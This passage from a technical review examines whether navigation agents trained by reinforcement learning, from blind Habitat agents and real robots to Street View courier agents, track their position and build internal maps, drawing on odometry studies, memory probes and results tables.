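An agent in an unfamiliar building can't rely on stored views. In Habitat, a "GPS+Compass" sensor normally gives the agent its exact position and heading relative to the start, though no real GPS receiver is that precise indoors. With this sensor and a depth camera, the agent that Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues trained with DD-PPO succeeded 99.6% of the time.

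*The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation* (Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) reports that success fell to 0.3% in a more realistic version of the task, which has noisy camera images, movements that vary like those of a real robot, and no position sensor. Success fell even though the realistic version has a looser definition of success, which lets the agent stop farther from the goal.

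In *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, Partsey and colleagues tested which change mattered most by training an agent that faced the same noise but knew its true position. It succeeded 99.8% of the time, with an SPL of 80%, close to the 84% of a planner that had the complete floor plan and faced the same unreliable movements. An agent can therefore learn to cope with the noise, and the missing position is the main obstacle.

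Datta, Maksymets and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents*, ran the opposite experiment, removing the position sensor in a simulator without noise. They also introduced a measure that gives partial credit for ending near the goal. Each episode scores

$$\left(1 - \frac{d_T}{d_0}\right) \frac{\ell}{\max(p,\,\ell)}$$

where $d_0$ and $d_T$ are the walkable distances to the goal at the start and the end, and $\ell$ and $p$ are the same path lengths as in SPL. An agent that walks efficiently towards a goal 10 m away but stops 1.5 m short scores about 0.85 on this measure, called SoftSPL, and 0 on SPL.

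| Source of position | Success rate | SoftSPL | Average final distance from goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 0.73 | 1.57 m |
| Intended size of each move | 31.1% | 0.80 | 1.05 m |
| Movement estimated from depth images | 53.5% | 0.81 | 0.96 m |
| True position | 94.8% | 0.87 | 0.39 m |

The second agent counts every forward move as 0.25 m, so its position estimate is wrong after the first collision. The agent without any position estimate has a high SoftSPL, which shows that it usually heads for the right area but stops in the wrong place.

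### Estimating movement from pairs of images

The third agent in the table has a visual-odometry module, a separate network that estimates how the camera moved between two successive images. Datta and colleagues collected 72,000 pairs of depth images from simulated trips and trained the network to predict the movement between them, with the simulator supplying the correct answers. At each step, the estimate updates the goal's coordinates relative to the agent:

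$$\hat g_{t+1} = R(-\hat\omega_t)\,(\hat g_t - \hat m_t)$$

This is path integration in coordinates centered on the agent, so the goal's position changes as the agent moves and turns. Suppose the goal is 3 m ahead and 1 m to the left. After the agent moves forward 0.25 m, the goal is 2.75 m ahead and still 1 m to the left. If the agent then turns 30° left, the goal is 2.88 m ahead and 0.51 m to the right.

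The module's network learns to estimate single movements, and a programmed formula adds them up. The module takes only two images at a time as input and keeps no memory of the building. A researcher can train a navigator with perfect position data and later substitute the module's estimates, or fit a new module for a different robot without retraining the navigator.

Zhao and colleagues trained such a module on a million image pairs in the realistic setting. They used a separate network for each type of action, because a forward move and a turn change the image in very different ways. This raised the success rate from 68% to 75% on their validation buildings. They also penalized the module if swapping the two images did not reverse its estimate, since the swap amounts to undoing the movement. With these and other improvements, the success rate reached 71.7% in the test of the 2020 Habitat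 Challenge, a public competition. The previous best was 64.5%, from a system that built an explicit map.

Partsey and colleagues enlarged both the module and its training set. They also added mirror images and averaged the module's estimates over several versions of each image pair.

| Source of position in the realistic task | Success rate | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Basic module, 0.5 million image pairs | 64% | 52% |
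| Smaller improved module, 1.5 million pairs | 85% | 68% |
| Larger improved module, 5 million pairs | 96% | 77% |
| True position | 99.8% | 80% |

The largest module also reached 94% success on the 2021 Habitat Challenge test. It did less well in Matterport3D, whose buildings differ from those it was trained on. Success there was 79.4% with the module and 94.4% with the true position, so most of the loss came from estimating movement. On a real robot, only one of nine attempts succeeded. The robot covered 92% of the distance on average, but stopping in the right place was again the hardest part.

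Partsey and colleagues take these results as evidence that navigation may not require an explicit map, though they add that mapping might still help an agent track its position over long distances. They don't examine whether the navigator's own memory contains an implicit map. Like the blind agent, this navigator receives a position estimate from outside, so its success is not evidence that its memory can do path integration.

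### How much position tracking reward can teach

An agent with recurrent memory could in principle learn from reward alone to estimate its movements and add them up. Zhao and colleagues cite results from Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, whose sighted agent without the position sensor had an SPL of 0 after 100 million training steps and 15% after 2.5 billion, with no noise. The agent seems to learn some useful tracking, but slowly and not precisely enough to stop reliably at the goal.

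Datta and colleagues tried to speed this up with auxiliary losses. Training the agent's memory to predict the goal's current relative position raised success from 9.9% to 19.2%. Training it to predict only the latest movement resulted in 9.0% success. An agent can estimate its latest movement without learning to add up earlier ones, but the goal's relative position depends on all of them. Both agents succeeded much less often than the one with a separate odometry module.

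One likely reason is that reward gives much less information. The odometry module is trained with the correct distance and angle for every pair of images, while the navigator gets a single number per step, which depends on obstacles and its choices as well as on whether its position estimate is correct.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Visual Odometry and Action Integration for PointGoal Navigation in Indoor Environment*, compared the two kinds of training within one system. Their odometry module learned without being given correct positions. It estimated a movement, used the depth image to predict how the view should change, and learned from the difference between the predicted and actual images. They also added an LSTM that receives only the agent's last action and whether it collided, and passes its output to the navigator.

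| Training of the added LSTM | Success rate | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| No LSTM, last action only | 65.7% | 45.3% |
| Reward only | 67.4% | 45.7% |
| Position estimates from the odometry module | 67.7% | 48.1% |
| Both | 71.9% | 51.2% |

The success rates vary by about 2 points between runs, so the gain from reward alone could be chance. Reward helped more when combined with position estimates. Cao and colleagues started from a navigator that had already trained with perfect position, although they describe the system as using no position signals for training. The experiment therefore tests whether reward can refine an existing system, which is easier than learning to track position from scratch.

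Reward may be enough to teach agents to track their position over shorter distances. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* trained agents by reinforcement learning on a task modelled on an experiment with macaques. The macaques used brief visual cues to steer to targets 1 to 4 m away. The paper reports that an agent with specialized modules kept an accurate belief about its position even when the researchers changed its controls or pushed it off course. Agents with less specialized modules did less well.

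A network that tracks its position is therefore evidence for emergence only if it wasn't trained on position. Banino and colleagues trained their integrator on correct positions. The network in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* received only velocity as input, but it was also trained on correct positions.

### Recent systems

Newer systems often build position tracking into the navigator but still train it on correct positions. *GUIDE* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a four-legged robot that receives the goal's coordinates only once, at the start. A recurrent network reads the robot's joint and motion sensors, and three small outputs predict its velocity, the goal's relative position and the starting point's relative position. The simulator supplies the correct values for these predictions during training, while the robot learns from reward to navigate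 with a depth camera.

In simulation, the robot reached the goal in 99.9% of trials among scattered obstacles and in easy mazes, and in 99.6% in hard mazes. Removing one of the three outputs made little difference in the easier settings, but in hard mazes success fell to 90.1% without the starting point, 70.9% without the goal and 53.5% without velocity. Wang and colleagues don't report a version with none of the three, so it is unclear how well the robot would track its position with reward alone.

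Legolas, an existing odometry network, was also tested in place of the position outputs, with a formula adding up the movements it estimated. Legolas estimated velocity more accurately than the original system, with an error of 0.07 m/s compared with about 0.12 m/s. But its estimates of the goal's position were off by 0.40 to 0.51 m, compared with 0.21 to 0.31 m for the original system. Training a network directly on the accumulated position penalizes small errors that all point the same way, which may explain the difference. The comparison is not entirely even, because Legolas was trained separately from the navigator.

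The success rates in simulation are not directly comparable with Habitat's, because Wang and colleagues counted a trial as successful if the robot came within 0.2 m of the goal, whereas a Habitat agent must also decide to stop there. Their physical robot did have to stop by itself, when it estimated that it was less than 0.2 m from the goal. On average it stopped 0.2 to 0.3 m away, which is accurate for walks of up to 56 m but often outside Habitat's 0.2 m radius.

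*LoGoPlanner* (Peng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) is a camera-based system that learns by imitating planned paths instead of from reward. It builds on a network already trained to reconstruct scenes and camera movements from video. On trips between points 4 to 10 m apart, it succeeded 57.3% of the time in simulated homes and 67.1% in commercial buildings. An agent trained with DD-PPO succeeded 0.4% and 5.3% of the time without a position sensor.

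The system still succeeded 49.5% of the time in homes without the extra training targets, so further training on position was not the main source of its success. Training it to estimate its movement and the goal's current position raised this to 52.4%, and training it to reconstruct the surrounding surfaces raised it to 57.3%. An older planner succeeded only 45.0% of the time in the same homes even when given its true position, so avoiding obstacles was also a serious difficulty. Peng and colleagues report that three real robots using the system succeeded in 17, 14 and 10 of 20 attempts each.

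Long indoor trips remain difficult. *DevGRU* (2026) identifies accumulated odometry error as a continuing weakness of PointGoal navigation. It proposes predicting corrected goal positions along the way, which limits the build-up of error without locating the robot on a global map.

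## Agents that can see

Wijmans and colleagues also looked for a map in the memory of an agent with a depth camera. This agent came from the earlier work on DD-PPO and had trained only in Gibson buildings. They could not repeat the memory transplant because the agent already takes almost the shortest path, so a second agent could improve little on it. Instead, they trained the same kind of occupancy decoder they had used for the blind agent and tested it in new Gibson buildings.

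Training improved the map of the agent with a depth camera by one score but not by the other. One might have expected a much better map than the blind agent's, because a depth camera shows walls from a distance.

| Source of the memory | IoU | Class-balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 40.1% | 61.8% |
| Untrained network | 42.9% | 53.1% |

### How the two scores can disagree

IoU for free space does not count blocked cells that the decoder labels correctly, whereas balanced accuracy averages the decoder's accuracy on free cells and its accuracy on blocked cells.

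Suppose a map has 8 free cells and 12 blocked cells. Decoder A marks every cell as free. Decoder B marks 5 of the free cells and 5 of the blocked cells as free.

| | IoU for free space | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder A | 8/20 = 40% | (8/8 + 0/12)/2 = 50% |
| Decoder B | 5/13 = 38% | (5/8 + 7/12)/2 = 60% |

Decoder A has the higher IoU, although its map contains no information about the building. The untrained network's scores follow the same pattern, so its decoder probably gave most cells the same label.

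Balanced accuracy is therefore the better guide, and the trained agent leads by almost 9 points on it. But its score of 61.8% is only about 12 points above that of a blank map, and the agent's camera must have shown it much of the scored area. Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing evidence either way. They concluded that if sighted agents keep a map, it is considerably harder to decode than the blind agent's. The sighted and blind agents' IoU scores are not directly comparable because they come from different buildings.

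### Easier solutions or a sparser map

Wijmans and colleagues suspect that agents learn to build maps only when the task has no easier solution. An agent with a camera can head for the goal, see a wall before hitting it and steer towards a visible doorway. It needs to remember much less than a blind agent, which has to rely on memory for every wall it has left behind.

They also mention that the sighted agent may instead keep a sparser map, such as a topological graph of connected places, and rely on its camera for the details. A decoder that has to label every cell within 2.5 m of the path would perform poorly on such a memory, even if the memory were very useful for choosing a route.

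An earlier experiment fits the idea that vision partly replaces memory. Sadek, Bono and colleagues (2021), in *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots*, ran sighted PointGoal agents on a real robot and used gradients to estimate how strongly each input affected the chosen action. The influence of the depth image peaked when boxes blocked the robot's way. It also rose when the robot was considering a change of direction on an L-shaped route, while the influence of the goal's direction stayed fairly constant. This is how an agent would behave if it mostly followed the goal's direction and looked for a way around obstacles as they appeared. However, the evidence comes from a few illustrated episodes, and the gradients don't show what the memory contributed.

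### A fast robot in a real building

*Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (Janny, Poirier and colleagues, 2025) studied a sighted agent's memory in much more detail, using 262 episodes with a real robot. The robot has a colour camera and four depth sensors, which together produce a list of distances to nearby obstacles. The agent's recurrent memory is a GRU with two layers of 1,024 units. The agent trained in simulation for 500 million steps, using PPO and a shaped reward like the blind agent's, with an added penalty for collisions.

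The agent receives one position estimate from its wheels and another from a standard localization program, which matches laser readings to a stored map that the agent itself never receives. During training, an auxiliary loss also required a linear layer to use the agent's memory to predict the goal's current position relative to the robot, and the simulator supplied the correct answer. If the memory records the goal's relative position, that is therefore at least partly because of this supervision. The auxiliary loss doesn't directly teach the agent where walls are.

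Three times a second, the agent chooses one of 28 combinations of forward and turning speed, and the robot keeps moving while it chooses. A real robot takes time to accelerate and brake, so Janny and colleagues measured how theirs responded to commands and added a model of those responses to the simulator. They compared the agent trained with this model to two agents trained without it.

| Training | Success in the agent's own training conditions | Success on the real robot |
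|---|---|---|
| Four fixed moves, no motion model | 91.6% | 0% |
| 28 speed commands, instant response | 98.3% | 10% |
| 28 speed commands, realistic response | 97.6% | 92.5% |

All three agents could navigate in simulation, but only the one trained with realistic motion could do so reliably in the real building. It succeeded in 92.5% of episodes, averaged over four rounds of 20, with an SPL (success weighted by path length) of 61.1%. To succeed, the robot had to stop within 1 m of the goal, compared with 0.2 m in simulation.

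### Predicting motion and correcting the prediction

Engineers often estimate a robot's position with a Kalman filter, which first predicts the position from the robot's last command and then corrects it using a measurement. In one dimension, the correction is

$$\hat p_t = \tilde p_t + K\,(z_t - \tilde p_t)$$

where $\tilde p_t$ is the predicted position, $z_t$ is the measured one, and $K$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the measurement is more reliable. If the prediction is 3.2 m, the measurement is 3.0 m and $K$ is 0.25, the corrected estimate is 3.15 m. Nobody programmed this into the agent, but Janny and colleagues tested whether it had learned something similar.

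In simulation, researchers changed how the robot responded to commands or added noise to its wheel odometry. To compare these changes on one scale, they replayed 1,000 five-second sequences of commands with and without each change and averaged the distance between the resulting paths. For the same average distance, noise in the odometry reduced the success rate most. Changes to the robot's response time and damping, which affect how it reaches a new speed, reduced it almost as much.

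This test can't distinguish a learned model of motion from well-tuned reflexes. The agent evidently depends on its sensors and on the kind of motion it practised with, as an agent that predicts and corrects would, but an agent that only reacts could also fail when its robot changes. A driver who always brakes at the same distance from a junction will overshoot in a car with weaker brakes, even if the driver never predicts where the car will be.

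The researchers also trained linear probes to predict the robot's future positions from its memory at a single moment. In new simulated buildings, the average error was 0.77 m over the next 20 steps, or about 6 seconds, during which the robot can travel up to 6 m. Some predicted paths turned where the robot later turned, but the predictions became unreliable further ahead. Janny and colleagues take this as evidence that the memory contains a plan over a short to medium horizon.

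Another version of the probe had an error of only 0.44 m, but this is weaker evidence about the memory because the probe also received the action just before each future position, and the agent chose most of these actions after the memory was recorded. Even the 0.77 m error is hard to judge without a simple baseline. The agent's inputs include its velocity and the goal's position, so a probe could predict much of the path by extrapolating from the robot's current speed and a gradual turn towards the goal.

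### Where the planning stops

To look for longer plans, Janny and colleagues examined the agent's estimate of its future reward. In one episode, people blocked the doorway on the robot's route. The estimate fell as the robot tried another way and became negative when it could not get past glass panels. The estimate rose sharply when the robot turned back, before it had made much progress towards the goal. The estimate therefore seems to reflect which route the robot is on as well as its next move. However, this evidence comes from a single episode that the researchers analysed afterwards.

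They found no evidence that the robot made correct long-term plans. It sometimes entered areas that a person could have seen were blocked, which they call "tunnel vision." They also compared its actions with those of a planner that had the floor plan. The two often agreed near doors, but the robot failed every time on one trip where the walkable route was much longer than the straight line, the kind of trip where a map of the building would be most useful.

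### The local map in the robot's memory

Janny and colleagues then trained a decoder on simulated buildings to draw the 3 × 3 m area centred on the robot. They tested it in their own building, both in simulation and on data from the real robot. They report that the decoded maps agreed very well with the real layout, even around doors and transparent walls. Most of the researchers work at Naver Labs Europe, whose *Foundation Models for Robot Navigation* describes the memory as holding "elements of emerging maps."

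This is better evidence of an occupancy map than the depth-camera result, but it may not show that the robot remembers one. The edges of the decoded square are only 1.5 m from the robot, so its depth sensors cover much of the area at that moment. The decoder made large errors in the zone the sensors don't cover. If the memory kept a good record of obstacles the robot had recently passed, the decoder should have filled in much of this zone. The errors suggest the map comes mostly from the current view.

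The researchers also combined many of these small maps into a floor plan of the whole building. They used the robot's position estimates to place each map, so the plan does not show that the memory contained the whole building at any one time. They do not report an untrained-network control or a decoder that receives only the current sensor readings.

Erasing the memory tests more directly how much the robot depends on its past. Each time the researchers erased the memory, they also moved the origin of the coordinates to the robot's current position, so the agent faced an ordinary new episode. This avoided the mismatched coordinates that complicated the memory test on the blind agent.

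| When the memory was erased | Success rate | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 40% | 32.3% |
| Within 2 m of the goal (the normal setting) | 100% | 63.3% |
| Near the goal and every 30 seconds | 85% | 58.9% |
| Near the goal and every 10 seconds | 80% | 59.9% |
| Near the goal and every 3 seconds | 75% | 55.9% |

Janny and colleagues report that when the robot's memory is erased often, it forgets which areas it has explored and gets stuck. It still reaches three quarters of its goals when it can remember at most nine decisions, whereas the blind agent's performance kept improving until its memory covered about 1,000 steps. This difference is consistent with the idea that sight makes a long memory less necessary, although the two tests used different buildings and different definitions of success.

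Erasing the memory may have reduced success even less than it appears. The paper reports 14 test episodes, but success rates of 85%, 80% and 75% are impossible with that number and correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 20. On the full set of 20, the robot's normal success rate was 92.5%. If that is the right comparison, erasing the memory every 3 seconds reduced success by about 17 percentage points instead of 25.

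The robot did worst when its memory was never erased, because it tended to stop too early. The researchers think erasing the memory near the goal helps because the robot must otherwise keep converting the goal's original coordinates to match its current viewpoint. A long memory can therefore make the last metre harder, even if it helps the robot choose a route.

### A representation organized around the goal

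Other studies give reasons to doubt that sighted agents need a map or represent space in a map-like way. *Lessons from reinforcement learning for biological representations of space* (Muryy, Siddharth and colleagues, 2019) analysed a network that Zhu and colleagues published in 2017. The network receives the current camera image and an image of the target view, and learns from reward which way to move. It has no recurrent memory, and the researchers examined it in the rooms where it had trained.

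For each combination of place, viewing direction and target, the network produces an internal state of 512 numbers. Muryy and colleagues measured whether states for nearby places were more alike than states for distant ones. In a simulated bathroom, the distance between two states had a correlation of only 0.09 with the distance between the two places. The correlation rose to 0.67 when they compared only states with the same target and viewing direction.

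In a t-SNE plot of the states, the points were grouped mainly by target. Within one group, they were separated by viewing direction, and position changed gradually along strips of points that shared a viewing direction. A non-linear decoder could still recover the agent's position.

A network's state can contain information about position even when the correlation is low. For example, a state might consist of three numbers, two for the agent's coordinates in metres and a third that is 0 for one target and 100 for another. Two places 4 m apart would have states 4 units apart if the target is the same, but the same place would have states 100 units apart if the target changes. Across all pairs of states, distance between states would correlate very weakly with physical distance, even though the first two numbers give the agent's position.

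The researchers therefore also tested whether the states were arranged geometrically. They averaged the states for two places and decoded a position from the result, which should lie halfway between the places if the arrangement is regular. For comparison, they built a representation by hand from the angles between visible points. The hand-built representation's errors grew steadily as the two places got farther apart, which they say is expected of a geometric representation. The network's errors did not grow steadily with distance.

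These results are good evidence that this network represents space in a way that depends heavily on its current task, which conflicts with O'Keefe's requirement that a map be independent of the animal's goals. The results provide little evidence about whether an agent can build a map during an episode, because this network could store the layouts of its rooms in its weights and had no memory for piecing together a new one.

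### Finding a hidden goal without any memory

Govoni and Romanczuk (2025), in *Visuospatial Navigation Without Distance, Prediction, Integration, or Maps*, tested how simple a successful navigator can be. Their agent has to find an invisible circular patch in a square arena with four distinguishable walls. It sees along 8 lines spread over 144° and detects only which wall each line meets. Its network has fewer than 300 parameters and no memory, so the same view always produces the same action. Govoni and Romanczuk trained it with an evolutionary method instead of reinforcement learning and scored it by how long it took to reach the patch and how far away it ended up.

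The agents reliably found the patch from random starting points. Depending on the training run and the input, they used one of three main strategies:

- **Straight segments with sharp turns.** The agent turns when two neighbouring corners of the arena appear at certain angles in its view. The places where this happens form a curve across the arena, which the agent uses as a signal to change direction.
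- **Loops that drift towards the patch.** The agent keeps turning and samples views in every direction, with a small bias towards the goal. This strategy coped better with noise in the visual angles.
- **Direct paths.** This strategy appeared when the researchers added the distance to each wall, so it is an exception to the "without distance" in the paper's title.

To distinguish the strategies, Govoni and Romanczuk measured how long agents kept their initial heading and how predictable their direction was at each place. These measures describe only behaviour, but the agents had no memory, so they could not have built up a map during the episode.

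The patch and the walls never moved, so training could store the right response to each view in the weights. It did the same for the blind agents that trained in a single building and failed everywhere else. The arena also had no obstacles, and its walls were always visible. The experiment shows that reaching a hidden goal from any starting point in a familiar place is not evidence of a map.

### Why views are hard to combine

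A sighted agent might also lack a good map because its memory is poorly suited to building one. The agent has to update the position of everything the camera has seen whenever it moves, as it does with the goal's coordinates in visual odometry. A 30° turn shifts a landmark 1 m away by 0.52 m relative to the agent, and one 4 m away by 2.07 m. The correction depends on both the turn and the remembered position, so the network has to multiply new information by stored information.

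An ordinary LSTM computes the new content for its memory by adding the two:

$$g_t = \tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous memory, and the other symbols are learned weights. The LSTM's gates multiply the memory, but they can only shrink a stored coordinate. They can't reverse its sign, which a half turn requires. An LSTM with many units can approximate the calculation, but it has to learn to do so.

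Yang, Frivik and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, tested this weakness separately from navigation. They showed recurrent networks a series of landmarks from a moving viewpoint, along with the movement between views. At the end, each network had to recall every landmark's label and position relative to the final viewpoint. The LSTM, the GRU and two newer designs, S4 and Mamba, learned to recall the labels but made large errors in the positions, especially for landmarks seen early. S4 and Mamba, which are known for their long memories, made the largest position errors.

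The remedy was an extra multiplication:

$$s_t = W_s x_t + b_s, \qquad g_t = \tanh\left(s_t \odot (W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b)\right)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The factor $s_t$ depends on the current input, which includes the agent's movement, and it can be negative or greater than 1. With this change, the networks recalled both labels and positions well. Yang and colleagues call this design a spatially-enhanced recurrent unit, or SRU.

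They then trained navigation agents that differed only in their kind of memory and tested them in 120 new simulated environments. Each agent had a forward-facing depth camera and received the goal's position relative to itself at every step. The best SRU also had a modified gate.

| Environment | LSTM | Best SRU |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 70.3% | 76.0% |
| Pillars | 78.2% | 81.0% |
| Stairs | 33.1% | 82.8% |
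| Pits | 72.7% | 75.6% |
| Overall success rate | 63.5% | 78.9% |

The overall gain over the LSTM is 15.4 percentage points. Yang and colleagues give a figure of 23.5%, which is the relative improvement over existing recurrent networks. Most of the gain comes from the stairs, where structures hide much of the surroundings. In the other environments the gain is only 3 to 6 points. Image processing also mattered a great deal, since the success rate fell to 50.5% without the layers that select relevant parts of the depth image.

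On a different simulated robot, the SRU agent also did better than an agent that used an explicit map of its surroundings and a record of its recent path. The SRU agent's success rate was 78.3%, and the mapping agent's was 60.4%. The mapping agent's record covered only about 20 m, which was too short for a dead-end corridor of about 30 m. In an example with pits, the SRU agent avoided pits that had left its field of view, even while moving backwards, whereas the LSTM agent didn't. One would expect this behaviour from an agent that remembers where obstacles are.

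The main reward here depended on the straight-line distance to the goal, so unlike the blind agent's reward, it didn't indicate the shorter way around an obstacle. The agent received it only in the last 2 seconds of an episode and at occasional random checks. Agents can therefore learn to navigate long distances without a reward computed from the floor plan at every step. The landmark test shows what an SRU can store when researchers train it on positions, but the success rates don't show whether training with reward teaches it to store the same things.

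The difficulty of combining views may also explain the mixed result with the depth camera. The blind agent's positions are always in coordinates fixed at the start, so it can store the location of a collision without converting it. The agent with a depth camera has to convert each view to those coordinates before adding it to a map, and its LSTM may never have learned to do this well. One could test this by training two agents that differ only in their recurrent units and applying the same occupancy decoder to both.

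More recent designs build more spatial structure into the memory. *Visual Navigation Transformer with Pose Attention* (2026) points out that SRUs still add observations in the order they arrive, and instead organizes them by where the robot made them. *Supervising Recurrent Vision Transformers from Bottlenecked Context* (2026) trains a recurrent visual memory to locate a pictured scene relative to the robot's current position. The training data includes the correct positions, so the spatial memory comes from supervision.

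## Finding the way across a city from street photographs

The sighted agents in the previous section moved around buildings or small simulated environments. In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map*, Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues (2018) trained agents to travel several kilometres through parts of London, Paris and New York, using photographs from Google Street View. The agents have no map and no position sensor, but the researchers test them in the same streets where they trained. Their weights can therefore store a city's layout, so reaching a distant goal is weak evidence that they built a map during the episode.

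### The courier task

The environment, called StreetLearn, is a graph of 360° photographs about 10 m apart, with links between neighbouring ones. The regions contain 7,000 to 65,500 photographs and are up to 5 km across. The agent sees a 60° section of the current photograph, reduced to 84 × 84 pixels. It can turn left or right by 22.5° or 67.5°, or move forward to the next photograph if a link is in view.

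An episode lasts 1,000 steps and starts at a random place and heading. The agent receives a description of a goal and has to come within 100 m of it, about one city block. It then earns a reward proportional to the length of the shortest route to the goal from where it received the description, and gets a new goal. It doesn't have to stop at the goal. Stopping was especially hard for PointGoal agents without a position sensor.

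The goal description is fixed to the city, unlike PointGoal coordinates. The agent doesn't know where it starts, so it has to recognise its surroundings before it can use the description. In a city it had never seen, it would have nothing to connect the description to, and Mirowski and colleagues say the task rules out navigating a new city without retraining.

### Goals and rewards

The researchers describe a goal by its distances to 644 landmarks. Entry $i$ of the description is

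$$g_i = \frac{e^{-\alpha d_i}}{\sum_k e^{-\alpha d_k}}$$

where $d_i$ is the distance from the goal to landmark $i$ and $\alpha$ is 0.002. If there were only three landmarks, at 100 m, 600 m and 2,100 m from the goal, the entries would be 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. They contain no information about what the landmarks look like, so the agent has to learn which views belong to which part of the city.

The agent doesn't depend on this description of the goal. Plain latitude and longitude worked at least as well, and removing seven eighths of the landmarks made little difference. An agent with no description of the goal learned to run in ever larger circles and got much less reward, so efficient exploration alone doesn't explain the results.

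An untrained agent would hardly ever reach a goal 5 km away, and would therefore learn almost nothing from the reward. Training starts with goals within 500 m and gradually extends the range to the whole region. The agent also earns part of the reward early:

$$r_t = r^g \max\left(0,\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{200 - d_t}{100}\right)\right)$$

Here $r^g$ is the full reward for the goal and $d_t$ is the agent's distance from it in metres. At 150 m, the agent earns half the reward. It can earn rewards like this only once per photograph, and only while getting closer. Unlike the blind agent, it gets no reward for progress beyond 200 m. Mirowski and colleagues avoided a larger radius because the agent might learn to follow the rising reward instead of using the description of the goal.

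*The StreetLearn Environment and Dataset* (Mirowski, Banki-Horvath and colleagues, 2019) reports that an agent learned nothing useful in Pittsburgh's hilly South Shore region. This may be because the training schedule measures distance in a straight line. A goal 500 m away across the river can be kilometres away by road, so the early goals, which were meant to be easy, may have been too hard.

### A separate pathway for each city

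The agent's network has three parts:

- **A visual encoder** turns the image into 256 numbers.
- **A local pathway**, an LSTM with 256 units, receives these numbers and the description of the goal. Each city has its own local pathway.
- **A policy pathway**, another LSTM with 256 units, chooses the action. It receives the encoder's output, the last action and reward, and 64 numbers from the local pathway, but never the description of the goal.

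Mirowski and colleagues hoped that the local pathway would turn the goal's fixed location into directions relative to the agent, which the policy pathway could follow in any city.

The researchers also added an auxiliary loss that trains the local pathway to predict the agent's compass heading, using the correct heading from the simulator. The agent can learn the task without this loss, but the loss improves learning. A simpler agent with a single LSTM and heading prediction did as well as the complete design. The separate local pathway is therefore unnecessary in one city, and its advantage is that the researchers can replace it.

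To prepare the agent for a new city, the researchers freeze the weights of the encoder and the policy pathway and train only a new local pathway. The learning signal still passes back through the policy pathway.

In 2019, Mirowski and colleagues compared trained agents with a planner that always takes the shortest route. These are the average rewards per episode:

| Region | Shortest-route planner | Agent trained in this region only | Agent trained in five regions |
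|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street, New York | 809 | 782 | 745 |
| Union Square, New York | 750 | 721 | 681 |
| Hudson River, New York | 721 | 615 | 621 |
| CMU campus, Pittsburgh | 755 | 473 | 313 |
| Allegheny, Pittsburgh | 760 | 669 | 571 |
| South Shore, Pittsburgh | 737 | 1 | Not included |

The agents trained in a single New York region earned 85% to 97% of the planner's reward. The researchers describe the loss from training in five regions together as small, but the reward fell by a third around the CMU campus.

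They also trained an agent in the four regions other than Wall Street and South Shore, and then trained a new local pathway for Wall Street. This agent earned 541 there, about 69% as much as the agent trained only on Wall Street. The 2018 results were better, with an agent trained in four other parts of Manhattan and then given a new pathway for Wall Street doing about as well as one trained in all five areas together. The 2019 agent had learned two of its four regions in Pittsburgh, which may have prepared it less well for Manhattan.

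### Where the knowledge of the city is

The shared parts of the network stay frozen during this transfer, so any knowledge specific to Wall Street must be in the new local pathway. It could be in the pathway's weights or in its recurrent memory, which builds up over only 1,000 steps per episode. The amount of training suggests that most of it is in the weights. Training in Greenwich Village lasted about 2 billion steps in a region with 17,227 photographs, or roughly 116,000 steps per photograph on average.

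Unlike the blind agents trained in a single building, the courier agent also has to work out where it is. Its recurrent memory can help with this by combining several views, even if the city's layout is stored in the weights.

### Learning a new area from aerial images

Li, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-View Policy Learning for Street Navigation*, tried to reduce the amount of practice an agent needs in the streets of a new area. They first trained an agent in four regions with pairs of images, one from the street and one from above, both showing the same place. The training minimized

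$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lVert f_s(x_s) - f_a(x_a) \rVert + D_{\text{KL}}(p_s \,\Vert\, p_a)$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss. The middle term makes the encoded street image $f_s(x_s)$ similar to the encoded aerial image $f_a(x_a)$. The last term penalizes differences between the action probabilities $p_s$ and $p_a$ that the network computes from the two images. At each step, the agent chose its action from one of the two views at random, so it had to be able to use either.

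The researchers then trained a new local pathway for an unfamiliar part of New York, using only aerial images for 500 million steps. Finally, they tested the agent there with street photographs.

| | With aerial images | Street photographs only |
|---|---|---|
| Goals reached before any practice with the area's street photographs | 34.5% | 10.5% |
| Reward before this practice | 29 | 5 |
| Reward after 100 million steps of practice | About 190 | About 50 |
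| Reward after 200 million steps of practice | About 280 | About 200 |
| Final reward | About 580 | About 500 |

The agent trained only on street photographs uses essentially the multi-city design of Mirowski and colleagues. After 100 million steps, or 100,000 episodes, it had reached about a tenth of its final reward. An agent that learned a new area within an episode would improve much faster, although this task makes such learning difficult because the agent can't interpret the goal's coordinates at first.

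The aerial training shows that the local pathway can learn something useful about an area without any of its street photographs. It may have learned the layout of the streets, independently of how they look from the ground. Or it may have learned which action suits each aerial image and then applied this to matching street photographs, since the network had also learned to encode the two kinds of image similarly. In either case, the agent still had most of the area to learn, because its initial reward of 29 was only 5% of the final one.

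### Goals the agent never practised

Sending the agent to unfamiliar goals in a familiar region better tests whether the weights hold something like a map. Mirowski and colleagues divided a region into squares and excluded the goals in a quarter of them from training, though the agent could still walk through these squares. The table shows how well the agent reached the excluded goals with the landmark description used in 2018 and with the latitude and longitude used in 2019.

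| Width of squares | Reward, landmarks | Goals missed, landmarks | Reward, coordinates | Goals missed, coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 km | 567 | 11% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 0.5 km | 293 | 20% | 724 | 0% |
| 1 km | 164 | 38% | 605 | 2% |

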